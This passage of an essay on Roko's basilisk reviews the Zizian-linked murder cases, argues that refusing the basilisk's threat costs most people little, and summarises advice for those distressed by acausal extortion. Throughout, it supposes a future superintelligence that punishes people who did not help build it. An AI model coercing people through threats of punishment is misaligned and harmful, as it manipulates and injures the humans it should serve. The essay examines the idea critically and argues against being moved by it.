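Rita and Richard Zajko died of gunshot wounds at their home in Pennsylvania on New Year's Eve 2022. Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder in June 2026. According to WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), she has denied killing them and suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* quotes the district attorney: "We don't have a smoking gun." His evidence includes text messages, and shell casings from her backyard in Vermont that he says match those at the scene. He also says she did not act alone, but that he doesn't know who helped her.

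The last two deaths came three days after Lind's. David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, stopped a car on a Vermont highway, and a shootout killed him and a passenger, Ophelia Bauckholt. Prosecutors say the driver, Teresa Youngblut, opened fire on Maland. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty. At a hearing in September 2026, the first in more than a year, the judge complained that the two sides were exchanging evidence too slowly, and she set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

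Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. Police arrested her in Maryland in February 2025, along with Michelle Zajko and another associate. She faces a federal charge of possessing guns and ammunition as a fugitive and has pleaded not guilty. In March 2026 her lawyer told the court that she might not be mentally competent to stand trial, and the judge ordered an evaluation over LaSota's objection. At a hearing on 12 November she asked to represent herself (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*), and the judge warned her that it would be a big mistake.

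The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that in February 2026, seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states and none of their cases had gone to trial. By mid-November, still no trial had been held over any of the six deaths.

Nothing in these cases shows that fear of the basilisk, or a theory about refusing threats, caused a death. The blog post is evidence of what LaSota once believed, but other people face the murder charges, and their motives remain unproven. The circumstances include a dispute over rent, a witness due to testify, an estranged family and a traffic stop. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* suggests that such groups have a different attraction, because some newcomers to the community around LessWrong want an authority who will make them perfect by changing how they think, and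 then give them a role in saving humanity.

The man accused of murdering Lind later dictated to reporters a long letter addressed to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky declined to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime." His refusal harmed nobody and withheld the one thing the man had asked of him in the letter.

### Whether refusing means a changed life

For most people, refusing the basilisk only means carrying on as before. A nurse who has never worked on AI and gives no money to AI projects is already withholding her help, and she doesn't have to announce or renew her decision. A family that refuses to pay a kidnapper may lose a child within days, and Kant's honest man lost his friends and risked prison and death. The nurse loses nothing unless the agent one day exists and punishes her. She may need courage if she believes in the threat, but most people who hear of the basilisk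 don't believe in it.

Refusing requires more of someone whose ordinary work could help build the agent. An engineer who thinks a project would build a torturer should turn down a job on it, even if the salary is excellent. That is a real sacrifice, but a common one, since people also turn down jobs with arms manufacturers and tobacco companies. She would have the same reason to decline even if the agent had never threatened her.

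Small contributions are harder to judge. Paying for a chatbot funds a company whose research might, many steps later, contribute to a malign superintelligence. Parfit's example of the torturers shows that a contribution can be wrong even if nobody notices its effect, but the torturers knew what their machines did. Nobody knows whether a chatbot subscription makes a basilisk more or less likely. If advanced AI is too dangerous to pay for, that is a good reason to cancel the subscription regardless of the basilisk.

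Opposing the threat can also take over a person's life. Someone who gives up their friends and career to fight an agent that will probably never exist has already lost a good deal because of the threat. The sacrifice might be worthwhile if it made AI safer, but general concern about AI is reason enough to do that work, and someone motivated by it would probably choose a better project.

Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) compares the basilisk with the claim that advanced AI is inevitable, because both encourage people to treat the future as fixed and give up on deciding what it should be. The article criticises developers who believe that AI could kill everyone but go on building it. It mentions one, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic. The comparison is fair as a criticism of fatalism, but a developer who resigns is not refusing extortion. The danger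 these developers describe would fall on everyone, including those who stayed, and nobody has made it a punishment for leaving. In Nozick's terms, their prediction is a warning rather than a threat, so there is no threatener whose motive resigning could remove. Whether resigning is right depends on how it affects the project and whether the developer could do more good by staying. Someone who stays because "someone else will build it" is assuming that they would be replaced, which could be true or false whether or not anyone is afraid.

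### People distressed by the idea

Nobody seems to have counted how many people the basilisk seriously frightens. Roko's post mentioned someone who had nightmares about it, but later accounts describe reports of widespread panic as exaggerated. The best figure is Raemon's estimate of about one worried newcomer a month at LessWrong, which leaves out anyone who never writes to the site. Raemon also knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously without worrying about extortion, and who mostly get on with their jobs, hobbies and friendships. They show that people can take the theory seriously and still live calmly, though one person's acquaintances aren't a representative sample.

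A commenter on Raemon's post had been thinking about acausal extortion for about ten months. Reading about it, including Critch's essay on norms among distant minds, had left them feeling stuck, and they found parts of that essay more frightening than reassuring. They mostly feared that they had already thought about the extortionists in too much detail.

Yudkowsky advises against thinking about such agents in detail, in case doing so gives them a motive to carry out their threats. The problem is that someone who has been unable to stop thinking about the subject for months may conclude that it is too late. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* offers a more reassuring reason to stop. Raemon thinks a person would need something like a planet-sized brain to simulate a future AI well enough to make a specific deal with it, and that vaguely imagining one does not count. On this view, thinking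 about the agent in more detail gives it no motive to carry out its threats and only prolongs the person's fear.

In *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a reply to another worried newcomer suggests first checking whether fear has affected their reasoning. Fear can make the most alarming interpretation stand out and make people less rigorous about whatever upsets them. The reply rightly adds that people should be on a stable footing before they "approach the monsters".

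When first published in May 2023, *Worrying less about acausal extortion* told persistent worriers that they did not need more decision theory. Raemon later softened the post, and the revised version asks people who have been very distressed for more than a week to consider several explanations for their feelings.

Raemon's practical advice is the kind that people get for other anxieties. It is to try to sleep and eat properly, see friends, and exercise, starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is a struggle. Talking to a friend in person or by video is likely to help more than exchanging messages. Raemon also suggests a therapist or a self-help book on cognitive behavioural therapy, and recommends asking a psychiatrist about depression or anxiety if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent. Raemon calls these suggestions first guesses, and has never watched anyone go from being really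 worried to not being worried. But they carry little risk, and a person can follow them without first deciding whether the argument is sound.

One commenter objected that managing someone's feelings does not answer their argument, and that frightened people resent being told to move on. Raemon accepted that it can be hard to tell an irrational fixation from a reasonable response to something frightening. Raemon thinks AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century, and admits that a newcomer may find the arguments for that about as bewildering as those for acausal extortion. But someone worried about AI in general can usefully learn about it and perhaps help make it safer, while someone worried about the basilisk who has already decided not to help it has nothing further to do about the threat.

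People who are curious about decision theory can still study it. Raemon compares a distressed person's urge to work on the problem to the urge to text an ex at two in the morning. Acting on the urge might be a good idea at some point, but probably not until it has weakened.
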